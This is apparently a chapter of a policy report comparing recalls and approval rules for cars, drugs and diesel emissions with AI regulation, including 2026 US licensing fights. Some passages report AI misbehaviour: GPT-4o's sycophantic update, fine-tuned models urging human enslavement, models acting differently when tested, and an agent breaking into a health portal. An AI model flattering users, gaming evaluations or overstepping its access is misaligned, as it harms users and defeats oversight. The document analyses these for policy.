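- In nine, the car hit something ahead.
- In six, it lost control on a slippery road.
- In five, the driver seemed to have switched off the automatic steering by accident while the cruise control kept the car moving.

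NHTSA's testers also covered the camera that watches the driver and found no difference in when the warnings began, with or without the patch.

To address accidental switch-offs, Tesla had added a setting that noticeably slows the car when automatic steering ends. Owners of recalled cars had to turn it on in a menu and could turn it off again, even while driving, so a car counted as repaired even if its owner never used the setting. In Fortune (2024), safety researcher Philip Koopman summed up NHTSA's question to Tesla as "you have a remedy and it doesn't actually get turned on?"

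The 20 crashes after the recall don't prove that the patch failed. They occurred over about four months, a rate of about five a month. NHTSA had counted 216 crashes of the same three types in roughly the year to August 2023, or about 17 a month. But the later count was preliminary, not every car had the patch yet, and Tesla had released other safety updates in the meantime. NHTSA asked Tesla for mileage figures to make a fairer comparison. The inquiry was still open in April 2026, two years after it began, according to RecallCheck's *NHTSA Investigations*.

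Tesla's own data couldn't settle the question either. For the most part, its cars automatically reported only crashes that set off an airbag or a similar device, and airbags inflate in just 18 percent of the crashes that police record. AI developers' usage logs have a similar gap.

Remote patches have worked better on faults in the car itself. In June 2026 NHTSA closed an investigation into failing power steering in about 376,000 Teslas, after the company sent out software to address voltage irregularities (Quartz, 2026). Getting drivers to watch the road through a patch is harder. Driving software can be hard to patch even when there is no driver. Waymo, Google's sister company, updated its robotaxis in November 2025 because they were passing stopped school buses. On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into that repair because most of the incidents it had identified came after the update.

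Being able to send a patch quickly also doesn't make a company quick to decide that it needs one. In 2017, after investigating a fatal Autopilot crash in Florida, the National Transportation Safety Board asked Tesla and five other carmakers to monitor drivers' attention better. The board can't order recalls, and Tesla's recall came six years later.

### What Cruise left out

Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, could patch a software fault within weeks, but what it told regulators did more damage to the business than the fault did. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car braked, ran over her and stopped. Its software then mistook the collision for a side impact and pulled over to get out of traffic, dragging her about 20 feet.

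The next day, Cruise's staff met officials from the California Department of Motor Vehicles but did not mention the dragging, which the company knew about. The department later said it had seen video only up to the first stop. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise hired to investigate, concluded that staff had tried to show the full video but that a poor internet connection might have kept officials from seeing it. The firm blamed bad leadership and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators, and did not find that Cruise had set out to deceive them. But Cruise's first written reports to NHTSA also left out the dragging. In November 2024 Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report to influence an investigation.

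The California department suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, 22 days after the collision, and Cruise soon stopped driverless trips nationwide. In November Cruise recalled 950 cars and updated their software so that they would stay still after a similar collision. Its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, resigned that month. Cruise later paid a $1.5 million penalty to NHTSA and a $500,000 criminal fine. In December 2024 General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business, on which it had spent more than $10 billion.

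There is some evidence that competition contributed. The New York Times reported in November 2023 that Cruise insiders blamed a culture that put speed ahead of safety, and that Vogt wanted to dominate Waymo. That could explain why Cruise expanded so fast, but it doesn't show that a slower company would have found this fault. The collision was unusual, and the woman would have been badly hurt even if the car had stayed where it first stopped.

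California required permits for driverless cars and suspended Cruise's. An American AI developer that left the worst part of an incident out of its report could face penalties under laws such as California's SB 53, but it has no federal permit to lose. It could patch its model and keep selling it while officials were still investigating.

### Four days with a billion users

If a product has enough users, a fault can cause a lot of harm before even a fast patch arrives. Suppose a fault causes one harmful event per day for every million users. If the product has a million users and its maker takes 500 days to fix the fault, there will be 500 harmful events. With a billion users, there will be 4,000 even if the fix takes only four days.

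The second maker repairs its product 125 times as fast, but the product does eight times as much harm in total. The maker would have to finish the repair within 12 hours to limit the harm to 500 cases. Each of its users, though, runs a risk of only four in a million, compared with 500 in a million for users of the first maker's product. Quick repairs therefore look better to a customer than to a public health official, who has to deal with all 4,000 cases.

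A developer can reduce the total by giving a new version to a small group first. If 1 percent of the billion users had the faulty version for four days, it would cause 40 events. This helps only if the developer recognises the fault during the trial, which OpenAI failed to do in April 2025.

### Why OpenAI's tests missed the flattery

OpenAI finished releasing its flattering update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025. ChatGPT had about 500 million active users at the time, according to Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong*. The updated model praised people excessively and encouraged their anger, doubts and impulsive plans. Sam Altman called it "too sycophantic and annoying" (Goldman, 2025).

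OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains the mistake in unusual detail. The company had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone, including a training signal based on users' ratings. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting flattery. Testing each change separately could not have revealed this combined effect.

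OpenAI tested the combined model before release, but none of the tests measured flattery specifically. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users. Researchers at the company were studying emotional reliance, but their work wasn't yet part of the release process. OpenAI gave more weight to a favourable trial with users than to its expert testers' doubts, and later called that decision "the wrong call".

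The repair went well. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. This response was far quicker than any of the product recalls in other industries. But the flattery was so obvious that users complained at once. A model that gave slightly worse advice to a few vulnerable people might have stayed in use for months. OpenAI's account includes no estimate of how many people the flattering version harmed.

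The account doesn't mention rivals either, so it isn't evidence that OpenAI released the update to beat one. It fits the patching model better. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in less than a year, expected this one to be fairly subtle, and didn't announce it in advance. If updates had been harder to distribute, OpenAI would probably have paid more attention to the testers who had doubts.

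Afterwards OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour or personality as reasons to block a release, even when the numbers looked good. It also said it would test for flattery and might let volunteers try some updates early. Its decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra in 2026 suggests it took at least part of this seriously.

### What a patch cannot reach

When a developer releases a corrected version of an open-weight model, most users will probably move to it if it is better. But someone who wants the old model because of its fault, such as helping with break-ins, has no reason to switch. Companies that host open models can stop offering the old version, but they can't remove copies from private computers.

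Even ordinary patches depend on people installing them. Microsoft patched a flaw in Windows in March 2017, and two months later the WannaCry attack used that flaw to hit computers around the world, including some in English hospitals, as Jo recounts. The hospitals presumably wanted the patch, but a criminal with a model's old weights doesn't want to replace them with a safer version.

Open weights do have advantages for repairs. Outsiders can study a fault and fix their own copies without waiting for the developer, and a hospital can keep a version it has tested instead of having it replaced overnight. But these advantages protect only people who want a safer model.

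Patching a hosted model can prevent further harmful actions, but it can't undo the harm already done. A backup may restore company records that an agent deleted, and a bank can sometimes reverse a payment, but no one can take back a password, a patient's diagnosis or instructions for making a weapon once the model has revealed them.

Users' habits can also persist after a software update. Drivers who have learned to look at their phones while Autopilot steers may keep doing it after an update makes the warnings larger. Someone who has spent months asking a flattering chatbot to approve every decision won't necessarily stop when the chatbot becomes blunter, and may look for another that flatters them.

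The incentive to release early and repair later therefore carries over to AI, and it is probably stronger than in cars because developers update their models often. As with rushed launches, quick repair helps least with open-weight models and with harms that appear slowly, like those of Vioxx. It also does little about agents that act before anyone checks their work.

### Whether a patched model behaves as intended

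A patch to an ordinary program changes particular lines of code, which engineers can read. Retraining a model adjusts billions of numbers at once, and nobody can tell by looking at them what else has changed in the model's behavior.

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues showed that training a model on one narrow task can change its behaviour on many others. They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security holes that the user hadn't asked for. The retrained model gave malicious advice on unrelated subjects and sometimes wrote that AI should enslave humans. On a selected set of questions, about 20 percent of its answers were harmful in this way. The effect largely disappeared when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a lesson on computer security. No developer would use training like this as a repair, so the experiment doesn't measure how often real patches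 go wrong.

In an emergency, developers can give a model new standing instructions or restore an earlier version instead of retraining it. New instructions take effect within hours, but the model may not follow them reliably. Restoring an earlier version brings back familiar behaviour, along with any faults that version had. Months after the rollback, OpenAI's tests still showed GPT-4o doing poorly on self-harm requests in long conversations.

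If neither option is good enough, the developer has to decide how long to test a retrained model before releasing it. If the fault causes 1,000 harmful events a day among a billion users, two weeks of testing would allow 14,000 more of these events. Suppose that skipping the tests carries a 10 percent chance of introducing a new fault that is ten times as harmful. If the developer would notice the new fault in four days, skipping the tests causes 4,000 events on average, so it is the better choice. If the new fault would go unnoticed for 100 days, the average rises to 100,000.

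## Drug approval and whether it restrained races

In the United States, the FDA has to agree that a drug is safe and that it works before a company can sell it, so the company can't decide for itself how long to test the drug.

Congress created this approval requirement in two stages. Under the 1938 law that followed the sulfanilamide deaths, a company had to send the FDA evidence that a new drug was safe, and could start selling it if the agency didn't object within 60 days. In September 1960 the American company Richardson-Merrell applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative that many pregnant women in Europe were taking for nausea. Frances Kelsey, the FDA doctor who reviewed the application, thought the evidence of safety was thin. She repeatedly asked for more data, and each request restarted the 60-day period.

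In late 1961 doctors in Germany and Australia linked thalidomide to babies born with missing or shortened limbs. The drug injured about 10,000 children worldwide, at least 17 of them American. Some of the American mothers had got the drug abroad. Others had got it from doctors to whom the company had given more than two million tablets for testing, as the law then allowed.

In 1962 Congress reversed the default, so a drug now stays off the market until the FDA approves it, even if the agency misses its deadline. The company must also prove in well-controlled trials that the drug works. That requirement had little to do with thalidomide, which Kelsey had kept off the US market under the old law, but it greatly increased the evidence a company had to produce.

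The FDA also gained control over experiments on people and can stop a trial before it begins. Phase 1 trials test for toxic effects, usually in a few dozen healthy volunteers. Phase 2 trials test the drug on patients, often a few hundred, and phase 3 trials usually involve hundreds or thousands more. Carpenter (2024), in *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, calls this combination of compulsory experiments and a veto "approval regulation". The regulator needs the experiments to decide when to use the veto.

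### A race to produce evidence

Drug companies still race each other, as the makers of Celebrex and Vioxx did. But a company that cuts its trials short to beat a rival may not have enough evidence for FDA approval, so it has to race to produce that evidence.

Carpenter gives two reasons why this makes companies more careful. The FDA demands more proof than a company would want for its own purposes, so the company runs more experiments. Drug companies also earn the most from their newest products, partly because of patents, so a company that misleads the FDA about one drug risks trouble with the next.

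Drug approval also gives the public knowledge. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) relays law professor Amy Kapczynski's argument that people knew little about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a reason to find out.

An approval process improves the evidence companies submit only if it rewards the best evidence. Under a 1984 law, the first company to challenge a drug's patent with a generic version could get 180 days as the only seller of a generic. Companies' representatives began camping outside an FDA building, in some cases for weeks, to be first in line, which did nothing to improve their applications. The FDA ended the queues in 2003 by letting every company that applied on the first day share the exclusive period.

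### Review deadlines and look-alike devices

Each month a company waits for approval costs it sales, about $200 million for a drug that sold as well as Vioxx. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees to pay for more reviewers, and in return the agency accepted deadlines. The typical review of a standard drug fell from about 27 months in 1993 to about 14 in 2001.

Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008), in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, found that the FDA's approvals clustered just before its review deadlines. The odds that a company later withdrew a drug for safety reasons were 5.5 times as high if the FDA had approved it in the two months before its deadline. The plausible range was wide, from 1.3 to 27.8, because companies withdrew few drugs. FDA staff disputed the data, but in 2012 Carpenter and other colleagues again found more safety problems among drugs approved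 just before a deadline.

Part of the pattern may come from the order in which reviewers work. If they leave the most doubtful drugs until last, approvals of those drugs will cluster before the deadline and lead to more problems later, even if the deadline changed no decision. It is also hard to say how much of the pressure for faster reviews came from competition. Companies wanted to sell sooner, but patients with AIDS and cancer had also campaigned for faster reviews.

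Medical devices can reach the market more easily than drugs. Under a 1976 law, the riskiest new devices need their own evidence of safety and effectiveness. But for most moderate-risk devices, the maker only has to show that the product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, often without a clinical trial. The new device can then serve as the comparison for a later one.

In 2005 the FDA cleared the ASR XL, a metal-on-metal artificial hip, in this way. Its maker, DePuy, recalled it and a related model in 2010, after about 93,000 patients had received one. By then roughly one in eight had needed another operation within five years. *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip* (Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, 2013) traced the hip's clearance back through 95 earlier devices. Each change along the way may have been small, but together they produced a hip that surgeons began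 using before anyone had tested it in a clinical trial.

Boeing used much the same reasoning when it presented its flight software as an addition to an old system. An AI regulator that approved each model because it resembled the previous one would have the same problem sooner, because developers release new models every few months.

### What the gate costs

People who die because a good drug arrives late are much harder to identify than the victims of a dangerous drug the FDA approved, who eventually become known. In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), the economist Sam Peltzman tried to estimate how much the 1962 law had harmed patients. Companies introduced about 42 new drugs a year from 1951 to 1962, but only about 16 a year from 1963 to 1970. Peltzman blamed the law for nearly all of the fall and estimated that it harmed patients about as much as a 5 to 10 percent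 tax on medicines. He also argued that patients had wasted little money on useless drugs before 1962.

Critics pointed out that the number of new drugs had begun to fall before the law passed. In 1978 Henry Grabowski and colleagues compared the United States with Britain, where drug research had also become less productive. The decline was steeper in the United States, which suggests that regulation explains part of the American decline but not all of it.

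Peltzman's view of the old drugs looks weaker. After 1962 the FDA reviewed the effectiveness of medicines it had approved on safety alone. By 1984 it had ruled on 3,443 products and found 1,051, almost a third, ineffective.

Whether an approval requirement saves lives on balance depends partly on how quickly people would notice a bad product without it. Suppose the requirement delays 20 drugs by a year each. Nineteen are good and would each prevent 500 deaths a year, so the delay causes 9,500 deaths. The other would kill 5,000 people a year, and the requirement keeps it off the market. If doctors would have noticed the danger after a year, the requirement prevents only 5,000 deaths, fewer than it causes. If they would have needed four years, it prevents 20,000.

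This favours requiring approval before release for AI harms that are slow to appear or impossible to reverse, but not for faults that users would report the same day. The review must also be able to detect the harm. The FDA approved Vioxx, and a short review of an AI model wouldn't reveal an effect that takes years to develop.

### Whether drug rules fit an AI model

Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, conclude that a simple application of drug-style approval would suit frontier AI badly. Their objections concern conditions that the drug system relies on.

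A regulator must be able to define the product it approves. A drug is a molecule, and patients receive the same molecule that was tested in the trial. But an AI developer can change a model after testing by training it further, giving it new instructions or connecting it to new tools. Anthropic sells one underlying model as both Fable and Mythos, so a regulator would have to decide whether to approve the model, the two products or all three.

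Many proposals define the product by how much computing power went into training it. This is easy to measure in advance, but Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* calls it "a screen, not a definition of risk". Developers can stay just under a threshold, and better methods can produce a more capable model with the same computing power. Further training can also change what a model can do without pushing it over the threshold.

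The regulator must also know whom to regulate. Frontier AI meets this condition quite well, because few companies can afford to train the best models, and Carpenter notes that approval is more feasible with fewer producers. Open-weight models are the exception, because a developer could get approval for one that thousands of strangers then retrain.

Drug reviewers also have a fairly good idea of what might go wrong. They know, for example, that many drugs strain the liver, and they know how to estimate the risk. AI may pose dangers that nobody has thought of, or whose probability nobody can sensibly estimate. Economists call this Knightian uncertainty. OpenAI presumably didn't anticipate that its AI would break into an Australian health portal while researching medical spending. AI can also harm people who never used the product, whereas a drug mostly endangers the person who takes it.

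But regulators can name some AI dangers in advance, including help with cyberattacks and biological weapons. An approval requirement limited to those dangers would meet this condition much better than one covering a model's safety in general.

The last condition is a valid test. Being in a trial doesn't make a patient's liver tolerate a drug better, but a model may behave differently when it can detect that it is being tested. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a proposed federal framework for relying on things that don't exist yet, including evaluation methods, ways to measure loss of control, and a body of certified assessors. These would take years to build.

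Like AI safety tests today, drug trials in 1938 were not ready to support approval decisions. According to Carpenter, the FDA's standards and the science of drug testing developed together. Requiring approval for AI models might therefore give developers a reason they now lack to invent better tests, though until those tests exist, regulators would approve some models on poor evidence. Carpenter also thinks AI rules may be easier to reverse than rules in other fields, so governments could try parts of the drug approval system without adopting all of it.

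### For and against an "FDA for AI"

The AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, argues that a regulator has the most power when a product needs approval before sale, because the company can't earn anything from the product until it complies. After approval, the FDA's ability to act drops sharply. Large technology companies can treat fines as a business expense, but they would find it harder to ignore a refusal. The institute doesn't say whether the United States needs a new AI agency.

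The institute thinks drug-style rules would work best for specific uses of AI where a regulator can check whether the product works. For example, the success rate of a hospital tool that looks for tumours can be measured. For the underlying general model, it doubts that anyone can list all the possible harms beforehand, and suggests that banking rules, which address risks to a whole system, may be a better guide. It also admits that the FDA's approval requirements reduce competition between drug companies, and that industry fees may give those companies influence over their regulator.

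Opponents worry about who would control the approval of AI models. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, predicts that any power to hold back models "will inevitably become a tool of political power". It prefers voluntary testing by a Commerce Department centre, which Anthropic and OpenAI have given early access to their models since 2024. Critics such as Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson, whom the AI Now Institute quotes, also fear that licensing would cause technological stagnation and make America lose its lead.

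Both sides have a point about competition. An approval gate would stop a developer from beating a rival by skipping required tests, but it would also protect the developers that can afford the paperwork. The danger of political abuse was hypothetical during most of this debate, but events in 2026 made it less hypothetical.

### A voluntary review and a compulsory shutdown

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an order inviting developers to let the government examine their most advanced models before release. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (Ropes & Gray, 2026) describes secret benchmarks run by the National Security Agency and government access to a model for up to 30 days before the developer gives it to other trusted partners. An earlier draft allowed up to 90 days, and some in the industry had wanted 14 (BGR, *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order*, 2026).

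Officials had compared their plan to an "FDA for AI", but the order expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing (Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*). A commentary at Just Security argues that the president couldn't lawfully have created a licensing system by executive order, because he neither cited an existing law that allowed it nor obtained a new one from Congress.

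Ten days later, the Commerce Department nevertheless sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any export or transfer of its Mythos and Fable models, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Under the letter, giving a foreigner access counted as a transfer, even if that person worked for Anthropic. The company said it couldn't cut off only the people the letter covered, so it shut off both models for everyone that Friday night (Kahn, 2026).

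Weeks later the department lifted the controls. DW reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, address them and cooperate with the government. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog argues that export law probably doesn't cover a model's answers, because it is hard to export an answer that hasn't been generated yet.

OpenAI had a milder version of the same experience when, under government pressure, it first released GPT-5.6 only to organisations that officials had vetted (Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026)). In July two people told CNBC that the administration was now deciding who could use new models, but a White House official said the administration didn't approve releases (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026)).

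The libertarian Cato Institute calls the result "a licensing system in disguise". It dislikes the FDA's methods but thinks the White House's are worse in some respects, because a company has no published standard to meet and no clear way to appeal. According to Cato, the government justified the controls on Anthropic with spoken evidence and no expert report. The left-leaning Center for American Progress reaches a similar conclusion in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

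In Carpenter's terms, the government had used a veto without requiring experiments. Such a veto can still prevent harm if officials happen to be right. But it doesn't get developers to compete on evidence instead of competing for customers, because no developer knows what evidence would be enough.

The US government finished its review framework in August but didn't publish it. The framework tests whether models can carry out cyberattacks (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). Three people told POLITICO that open-weight models would be exempt (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models*). If they are right, the review leaves out models that nobody can recall once they are released, although the best open-weight models are less capable than the leading closed ones.

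Stan (2026) notes in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the big developers got a preview of the rules while open-source developers mostly didn't. The framework was still secret in mid-October, when Conner (2026) published *The Many Open Questions*. An outsider can't check whether reviewers apply it equally to OpenAI and Anthropic.

The reviewers' independence is also in doubt. Staff at the Commerce Department's AI safety centre, which is supposed to be independent, were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026). A White House that wants America to win the AI race has its own reasons to hurry a review. That pressure would come from politicians rather than the firms, and the request isn't proof of regulatory capture.

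In December the companies that had signed the White House accord agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum internal standards for technical safety controls by 31 January. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, points out that the pledges are voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline. An auditor who reports after a model's release can't block it the way Kelsey blocked thalidomide.

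### What Europe and China require

The European Union doesn't approve frontier models before release either. Under its AI Act, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must notify the European Commission, test for serious risks, reduce them and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers and, if necessary, order them to restrict or withdraw a model, which is closer to a product recall than to drug approval. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares the EU's code of practice with American state rules, finds that both rely largely on developers' own risk assessments.

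China comes closer to requiring approval before release. Under rules in force since August 2023, a company generally has to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities before offering a chatbot to the Chinese public. A 2024 technical standard describes the tests, including a bank of at least 2,000 questions. The tests mostly cover what a chatbot says, with politically forbidden subjects a priority, so a model could pass by refusing to discuss those subjects and still be very good at breaking into computers. The rules also don't apply to a model that a company uses only internally.

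### Who could block a model under the bills in Congress

In September 2026, Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill that would let the government block unsafe models. The bill might also let the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm (Reuters, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*, 2026). The talks had stalled by the end of the month (Everett and Gold, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026).

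Stronger proposals followed. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three that were under consideration in early December. A fourth, the Ban Superintelligence Act, has support from Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez (Wilkins, 2026, *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*). The table also includes the Senate draft, using the terms given in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

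| Proposal | Who would test or inspect | What would stop a model |
|---|---|---|
| Senate draft (stalled) | Undecided | A government finding that the model is unsafe, which the developer could challenge in court |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Licensed private verifiers | A government order against a dangerous model |
| MONITOR Act | Private verifiers | Lack of approval |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government staff inside the companies | Failing federal standards, or the commerce secretary's judgment that it is too dangerous |
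| Ban Superintelligence Act | A new Department of Artificial Intelligence | Lack of a permit to work on advanced AI |

The bills differ most in how they treat a model whose safety is uncertain. MONITOR would keep it off the market, as happens with drugs. FRONTIER has no binding federal safety standards, so the government would have to make a case against a particular model. Its July version, summarised in *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) from Trahan's office, required developers to publish a risk report by the time they released a model, but did not require them to wait for a response before releasing it.

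Anthropic's position shows how much the standard of proof matters. In June it said that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a fair process "grounded in technical facts" (EINPresswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026)). In October The Next Web reported that Anthropic had been circulating a bill in Congress that would require the government to show a court that a catastrophe was imminent. Kelsey could not have met that standard in 1960, because she had no proof that thalidomide harmed babies and had only found the application unconvincing.

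A strict standard protects developers from officials with a grudge, which is reasonable to want after June. Published criteria and a right of appeal would give some of the same protection without requiring the government to prove in advance that a disaster would occur.

SAFE is the strongest of the three bills that Hashim and colleagues compare, and the only one with support from both parties. It would let the government limit how fast a developer's models gain new capabilities, so it could slow the race as well as delay individual releases. But most of its rules would take effect only after 18 months, and developers will probably have replaced today's models several times by then.

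SAFE would also require tests before a developer used a model internally. A requirement that applied only to public releases would not have covered the internal OpenAI agent that broke into the Medicare portal.

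## Volkswagen's diesel cars and leniency toward national champions

New cars, like new drugs, need approval before they can be sold in the United States, and for cars this is a certificate from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). The EPA certified Volkswagen's diesel cars year after year from 2008 because their software could detect an emissions test. The approval authority in Germany, Volkswagen's home country, learned of the cheating only after American regulators had got the company to confess.

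### How the cars recognised a test

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion* traces the scheme to 2006, when Volkswagen's engineers began designing a diesel engine for the American market. The United States was tightening its limits on nitrogen oxides (NOx), gases that contribute to smog and asthma. The engineers realised they couldn't build a diesel that both met the new limits and attracted enough buyers, so they decided to cheat.

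An official emissions test takes place indoors, with the car on rollers. The driver follows a published sequence of speeds and hardly moves the steering wheel. According to the EPA's 2015 notice to Volkswagen, quoted in Autocar's *VW emissions scandal*, software in the company's diesel cars checked the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, the air pressure and how long the engine had been running. If these matched the official test, the car used its pollution controls fully. Otherwise it weakened them and emitted NOx at up to 40 times the legal limit.

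Carmakers had commercial reasons to weaken emission controls. *Report on the inquiry into emission measurements in the automotive sector* (Gieseke and Gerbrandy, 2017), which gives the findings of a European Parliament inquiry, mentions lower fuel consumption, cheaper parts and fewer refills of the fluid that cleans some diesels' exhaust. Buyers compare cars on such things. A carmaker with no rivals could have sold a less convenient diesel, so Volkswagen's case probably meets the definition of a competition-driven safety failure, although neither account names a competitor that Volkswagen feared.

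Volkswagen also used software updates to improve the cheating. Around 2012, parts in some cars began to fail, and engineers suspected the cars were spending too long in the cleaner test mode. They added the steering-wheel check to help the software recognise tests more precisely, and told regulators and customers that the update would improve durability and emissions. EPA's *United States' Amended Complaint* (2016) alleges that a March 2015 recall, which Volkswagen had offered as a remedy for high emissions, installed this update on cars that didn't have it yet.

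### Three cars on Californian roads

The discovery began with the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation that knew diesels in Europe polluted far more on the road than in tests. It wanted to test diesels sold under the stricter American limits to show European legislators that low emissions were feasible, according to a timeline by CAFEE (2019), West Virginia University's engine research centre. The university received about $69,000 for the work (Carder, Besch and colleagues, 2016).

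For *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (2014), Thompson, Carder and colleagues put portable measuring equipment in three diesel cars and drove them on motorways, in cities and up and down hills. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the NOx limit and another emitted 5 to 20 times the limit, but in a California state laboratory both emitted about half the limit or less. The third car, a BMW, met the limit on every route except a hilly one, where it emitted about ten times the limit.

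Thompson and colleagues warned that results from three cars couldn't support conclusions about diesels in general, and they didn't accuse anyone of cheating. But they had measured the cars' emissions in ordinary use, when the software could leave the pollution controls partly off.

American regulators had no such evidence from their own approval process. The EPA had run extra checks on some of Volkswagen's diesels in 2008 and on newer models in later years, but the cars had passed because the agency used the test that the software was designed to recognise.

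After the university's study, California's Air Resources Board worked with the EPA to find out why the cars' emissions were so high. For about 18 months, Volkswagen blamed technical faults, and it recalled cars to install new software. The board then retested the cars, found little improvement and tried different test procedures. In May 2015, a Volkswagen engineer wrote to colleagues, "We need a story for the situation!", according to the EPA complaint.

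The regulators could also stop Volkswagen from selling its next models. In January 2015 California told the company it wouldn't approve certain larger diesels for the 2016 model year until Audi, a Volkswagen brand, showed that they didn't have the same problem. The Long Tail Pipe's *Timeline of VW's Dieselgate* (2015), a blog post that draws on an EPA letter, reports that Volkswagen confessed on 3 September 2015, once it was clear that the EPA wouldn't certify its 2016 diesels. The EPA's formal notice followed on 18 September and covered about 482,000 cars, according to the California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*.

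Volkswagen eventually agreed to pay about $20 billion in penalties and settlements with American authorities. The affair also led to a recall of 11 million cars worldwide, according to Transport & Environment's *VW caught cheating emissions tests by US regulators after ICCT tip-off*.

### Why European authorities had not acted

European authorities had known since at least 2004 or 2005 that diesels polluted much more on the road than in the laboratory, but Gieseke and Gerbrandy found that none had looked for test-cheating software before September 2015. Most blamed an unrealistic test for the gap, though some officials had seen signs of something worse. In 2012 the European Commission's own scientists found a diesel that met emissions limits only between 20 and 30°C. An official called this "a clear case of “hard” cycle beating", but nobody followed it up.

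The American rules made suspicious behaviour easier to investigate. Carmakers had to tell the EPA about software that changed how the pollution controls worked, whereas Europe didn't require this for cars until 2016. The EPA could also test cars in its own laboratory. European tests often took place in the carmaker's laboratory, supervised by a contractor the carmaker had chosen and paid.

A carmaker could also choose which of 28 national authorities would approve its car, and the approval was valid throughout the EU. Only the authority that had granted an approval could withdraw it. A strict authority could therefore lose business to more lenient ones, and the dirty cars they approved could still be driven in its country.

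The European Commission's spokesperson defended its record by pointing out that European law already banned the cheating software, according to Agence Europe's *Commission defends itself after provisional report from European Parliament committee of inquiry*. The Commission believed national governments were responsible for looking for the software. That was a reasonable view of who had to enforce the ban, but it did not justify the Commission in ignoring its own scientists' suspicions.

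### Lobbying or protecting an exporter

Regulatory capture is one explanation for this leniency. Companies can capture a regulator by lobbying its officials, supplying most of their technical advice and later hiring some of them. But even without lobbying, a government may protect a national champion, a firm it favours because it competes for the country abroad. A captured regulator should be lenient with any company that lobbies well, including a foreign one, whereas a government protecting its exporter should be lenient mainly with that company and may be strict with its foreign rivals.

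Both seem to have happened in Europe. More than half the participants in the working group developing road tests came from the car industry or its suppliers, and Gieseke and Gerbrandy found that industry representatives kept reopening questions the group had settled. The road test that governments finally agreed on initially let new models emit 2.1 times the legal NOx limit.

Germany also had direct reasons to protect Volkswagen. The state of Lower Saxony holds 20 percent of the company's votes, and the car industry employs hundreds of thousands of Germans. Mary Nichols, who ran California's air agency, has recalled Chancellor Angela Merkel complaining in 2010 that the state's NOx limits were hurting German carmakers.

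A dispute over Fiat Chrysler is better evidence, because two governments looked at the same cars under the same law. Germany's approval authority alleged that some of them had illegal software, but the Italian authorities, which had approved the cars, disagreed. Italy may have been protecting a company with strong historical ties to the country, though its officials may also have been reluctant to admit that they had approved a faulty car.

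An exporter's home country can gain from leniency even if the world loses. Suppose a carmaker earns $1,000 on each dirty car, and each car's pollution does $1,500 of damage in the country where it is driven. The company sells one car at home and three abroad. Its home country gains $4,000 in profits and suffers $1,500 in damage, so it comes out $2,500 ahead. The importing countries suffer $4,500 in damage and get none of the profit, so their regulators have a much better reason to object.

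American banking offers a cleaner test of whether local regulators are more lenient. State and federal examiners took turns inspecting many of the same banks on a fixed schedule, and applied the same rules. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2014) found that federal examiners lowered banks' ratings almost twice as often as state examiners did. State examiners seemed to be more lenient because they gave more weight to the local economy. The paper found no support for the idea that they were lenient because they hoped to work for the banks later.

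The evidence on whether the European Commission favours European firms is mixed. A 2007 study by Aktas, de Bodt and Roll found signs that the Commission had used merger rules in the 1990s to protect European firms from foreign buyers. *Is E.U. Merger Control Used for Protectionism?* (Bradford, Jackson and Zytnick, 2018) examined more than 5,000 mergers over a longer period and found no such bias. The Commission answers to many countries with competing companies, so it may have less reason than a national regulator to favour any one country's companies.

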